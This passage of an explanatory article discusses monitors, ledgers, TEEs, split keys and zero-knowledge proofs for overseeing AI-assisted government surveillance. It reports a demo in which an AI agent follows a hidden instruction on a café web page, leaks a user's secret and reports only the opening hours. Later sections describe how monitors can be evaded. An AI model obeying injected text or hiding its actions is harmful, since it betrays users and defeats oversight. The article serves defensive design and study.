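When the user asks for the record, the ledger signs the number of the latest entry, say 40, together with a nonce from the user. The user's software then checks that it has received all 40 entries with valid signatures, so the provider can't leave one out without detection. The user sees every disclosure of their data to anyone, while the provider sees only the entries addressed to it, with the same text that the user sees.

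In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the ledger showed the request containing the secret. The user sent the provider a summary without the secret. A second agent inside the TEE then read the saved conversation, traced the leak to the web page and reported this to the provider, also without revealing the secret.

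The team also ran 723 tasks from a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The ledger increased the average time per task by 0.44 per cent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The agent completed only 13 per cent of the tasks, with or without the ledger. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched entries in the ledger, and when the team deliberately made the ledger fail, no requests went out. The developers ran these tests themselves on a prototype, and they don't claim a formal proof.

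CORDE would suit the ministry better than it would suit an inspector. As the user, the ministry could see exactly what the inspector received, which might persuade it to accept a monitor. But CORDE only prevents unrecorded disclosures. It doesn't require any disclosure, so a monitor could detect 300,000 intercepted calls without reporting them and still comply with CORDE's rules. Callers wouldn't have access to the ledger unless each counted as a user, and Shiina and colleagues don't deal with results that combine several users' data, such as a count of callers.

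### Four ways to limit what leaves

The designers of a monitor also have to decide how much it should reveal. Suppose the ministry has cleared its backlog and now transcribes only new calls. Its 10,000 operators record 1.5 million hours a month, or nine million ten-minute calls. Transcribing them at 200 times real-time speed takes 7,500 chip-hours, so the ministry keeps two of its servers, with 16 chips in total.

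| Method | What the recipient learns | Main cost | Whom people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Totals and broad topics | Cheap to run, but small violations disappear | Whoever wrote the counting program, and the chip maker if it runs in a TEE |
| Alert above a threshold | Whether a total passed the limit | Cheap to run, but violations below the limit go unreported | The same parties, plus whoever sets the limit |
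| Decryption keys split among several holders | Nothing until enough holders agree, then the content itself | Storing the recordings and guarding the shares | Enough of the holders to neither collude nor block a proper request |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise statement is true | Very heavy computation for large models | The mathematics, the proving software and whoever supplied the input |

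*Aggregate statistics* might tell the inspector that the ministry transcribed nine million calls and that many were about housing. Anthropic's Clio, one of the systems that Shiina and colleagues cite, reveals patterns of this kind in how people use a model. Another, Urania, adds *differential privacy*, which means putting random noise into the results so that no one person's data affects them much. For any possible report *r*, the program guarantees that:

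P(*r*, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(*r*, without it)

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The noise added to a count of people is typically about 1/ε, or ten people if ε is 0.1. An inspector could easily detect 300,000 extra people despite that much noise, but not ten people who had spoken to one journalist. Differential privacy is designed to hide small differences, so here it would hide an official's abuse of power along with the victims' identities.

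An *alert above a threshold* reveals even less, but a dishonest unit can stay under the limit. If the monitor reports only when the ministry processes more than 100 unauthorised people a month, the unit can process 1,200 a year without triggering an alert. The inspector can't set the limit to zero, because then every equipment fault would look like a violation.

*Split keys* let people look at the content only if several of them agree. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, needs only school geometry. Treat the key as a number, say 7, and choose a line that crosses the vertical axis there, such as y = 7 + 3x. The provider gets the point (1, 10), the agency gets (2, 13) and an independent body gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, while one point alone is compatible with every possible key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic.)

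This two-of-three rule lets the provider and the independent body open a recording without the agency's consent. If the rule required all three shares, the agency could block every inspection. Giving each recording its own key would also limit an inspection to the call that the inspector needs to hear, whereas a single key for each day would expose about 300,000 calls at a time.

With *zero-knowledge proofs*, no one would need to trust the chip maker. The ministry would compute a short proof that a certain program gave a certain result on hidden data, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original job. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported producing a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. If each of the nine million calls needed one such proof,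 the ministry would need 2.25 million chip-hours, 300 times as many as for the transcription. This estimate is rough because speech-recognition models are usually smaller, but a long call takes many runs. In April 2026, Bicakci still thought such proofs took too much computing to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

The ministry could instead prove only that the recordings had valid signatures and that it had counted them correctly. This proof doesn't involve the AI model, so it should take much less computation, though nobody seems to have published a figure for this use. It would cover only the recordings the ministry chose to include, so the inspector would still need attestation to connect the proof to what the chips did.

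### A monitor for the helpline

For the ministry, a threshold alert would probably work best, with split keys as a backup. The monitor would sit between the archive and the transcription program, inside the same measured virtual machine, so that every recording had to pass through it. It would check each recording for a valid signature from the helpline's phone equipment and count the different phone numbers on the recordings to estimate the number of people.

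To avoid counting a caller twice, the monitor keeps a 32-byte hash of each caller's number, or about 128 megabytes for four million callers. It computes the hashes with a secret key so that nobody can recover the numbers by trying every possible number. Both servers share one count, and a ledger like CORDE's stores the latest total so that restarting a server doesn't reset it. The monitor deletes the hashes after each month's report.

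The inspector sets two limits. No more than 900 recordings a month, or one in 10,000, may lack a valid signature. The number of different phone numbers may exceed the phone company's own count of helpline callers by no more than 1 per cent, so the limit is 4.04 million in a month with four million callers. The second limit is there in case somebody in the ministry obtains the signing key. Intercepted calls with a helpline signature would pass the first check, but most of them would involve people who had never called the helpline.

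At the end of the month, the monitor checks only whether both totals were within their limits. It enters the yes-or-no answer in the ledger, where the ministry can read it, and then sends it to the inspector with an attestation that includes the inspector's nonce. The monitor never blocks a recording, so a problem with the signatures can't stop the helpline's work.

### An honest month and three bad ones

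In the first month, a faulty recorder leaves 212 calls unsigned and the monitor counts 3.98 million phone numbers. Both totals are within their limits, so the inspector receives a "yes" without learning who called or why. The ministry has better evidence of its good conduct than an invoice would provide.

In the second month, an interception unit copies 300,000 calls into the archive. None of them has a helpline signature, so the report is "no". A more careful unit might first sign the calls with the helpline's key. The calls would then pass the signature check, but if they involved 230,000 people who had never called the helpline, the count would rise to 4.21 million and the report would still be "no". After the "no", the inspector requests a second report, agreed on by the parties in advance, that shows only which limit the ministry exceeded and by how much. If the ministry has no good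 explanation, the inspector and the provider combine their key shares and open a few of the recordings.

The unit could avoid all this by intercepting fewer people. In a month like the first one, it could add 688 unsigned recordings, or signed ones from up to 60,000 new phone numbers, without exceeding either limit. If it intercepted ten of one journalist's calls, the result would be the same "yes" as in a month when it followed the rules.

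In the third month, a software update stops the phone equipment from signing calls for six hours. This leaves 100,000 recordings without signatures, so the report is "no" even though the ministry has done nothing wrong. The inspector obtains the phone company's call records for that morning and gives them to the monitor, which compares times, lengths and phone numbers inside the TEE. It matches 99,960 recordings. The other 40 are well within the limit, so the inspector closes the case without anyone hearing a call. The records must come directly from the phone company because a dishonest ministry could invent them.

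On the tenth day of the fourth month, somebody restarts both servers without the monitor. This changes the software's measurement, so the new software can't produce a valid report. But if the inspector waits for the monthly report, nobody notices for 20 days, long enough for the ministry's 16 chips to transcribe about 1.5 million hours of intercepted calls. A signed daily message that the monitor is running would reduce this to about 77,000 hours. The ministry could blame a power cut, and the inspector couldn't tell from the missing message alone whether that was true, because a TEE doesn't guarantee that a service stays available. As in continuous attestation, a missing message should count as a failed check, and the contract should allow the inspector to visit.

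A ministry that wanted to avoid detection would probably leave the monitor on, since it could pass the monthly check and still transcribe the intercepted calls on an undeclared server.

### Secret rules and repeated reports

A hash can show that the monitor's rules haven't changed without revealing what they are. Developers have some reason to keep the rules secret, since people who know them can look for ways to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't say how long a period its monitor analyses at once, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly.

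The ministry's rules are simple enough to publish. An intelligence agency's monitor might need a secret list of the people the agency may lawfully target. Somebody could add a name to that list or exempt an entire archive. One protection is to require both the agency and the inspector to sign every change. The public would still have to trust that both had approved sensible rules.

Even very short reports can together reveal an exact figure. A monthly "yes" or "no" reveals at most 12 bits of information a year if the reports always arrive on schedule. But if the inspector may change the limit on phone numbers before each report, the inspector could halve the range of possible answers every time and find a stable number of callers among four million possibilities in 22 reports. That would take almost two years with monthly reports but about three weeks with daily ones. The ministry could therefore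 reasonably ask for limits that stay fixed for a year.

Commercial alerts reveal more. An alert with ten possible categories and four levels of severity carries up to 5.3 bits, so 10,000 alerts could carry 6.6 kilobytes, enough for about a thousand words of text. A dishonest monitor could leak information by encoding it in its choice of categories. Shiina and colleagues describe cumulative disclosure as an open issue for OpenAI's system, and their own ledger lets users inspect what has leaked but doesn't limit the total. Differential privacy makes it possible to set a limit, because the values of ε add up across reports. With one report at ε = 0.1, a person's data can make any given result at most 11 per cent more likely. After twelve such reports, it can make a given series of results up to 3.3 times as likely.

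### Refusal, inaction and human review

The agency may refuse to install the monitor. It can argue that a program written by outsiders, with access to all the agency's recordings, is a security risk, and that every update brings in new code. This is a fair objection. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's work on private computing, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for these systems.

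A supplier can make monitoring a condition of service, as Anthropic still does by requiring customers of its strongest models to keep 30 days of data. Anthropic acknowledged that its original retention policy could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". An agency could avoid the condition by changing supplier or downloading a model. A legislature would have more success making monitoring a condition of the agency's budget.

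An inspector may do nothing about a "no". That could be worse than having no monitor, because the ministry could truthfully tell the public that an inspector receives regular reports. The ledger would at least show when the monitor sent each report. The rules could also require the system to send any "no" unresolved after 60 days to a second overseer, and to publish the number of such cases every year. Cutting off the speech-recognition model automatically would be a stronger penalty, but it would also harm callers.

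Sometimes a person will have to listen to the recordings. If each recording has its own key, the inspector can open a few and stop once the answer is clear. If nine out of ten flagged recordings are intercepted calls, opening three at random gives a 99.9 per cent chance of hearing at least one. But after a false alarm, an innocent ministry might have to expose its callers' conversations to clear itself. OpenAI's customers could face a similar choice if they want to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given little detail about how it would handle false positives.

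The law can also require human review even where a system is designed to avoid it. US law obliges OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so the company keeps flagged images for its staff to check, even for customers whose data it otherwise promises not to retain. A government could extend such a duty to other categories.

### Which parts exist

Most of the components for the ministry's monitor exist in some form, but they are at very different stages:

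| Component | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated monitors that search customers' stored data and send limited alerts | Deployed on a limited scale: Anthropic's is in public beta, and OpenAI began rolling its version out in September |
| TEEs for AI chips, attestation and key splitting | Commercially available |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Closed test with a small group of companies |
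| A ledger that records each disclosure first | Working prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for large language models | Research prototypes |
| Attested records of a public agency's AI-assisted decisions | Proposed |
| A monitor that reports a government's violations to an inspector | Proposed in outline, and apparently never built |

Information on the status of OpenAI's two systems comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It also says that the company has not announced a date for a wider launch of Private Inference. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 ways of governing deployed AI models already rely on technology in commercial use, although their readiness depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.
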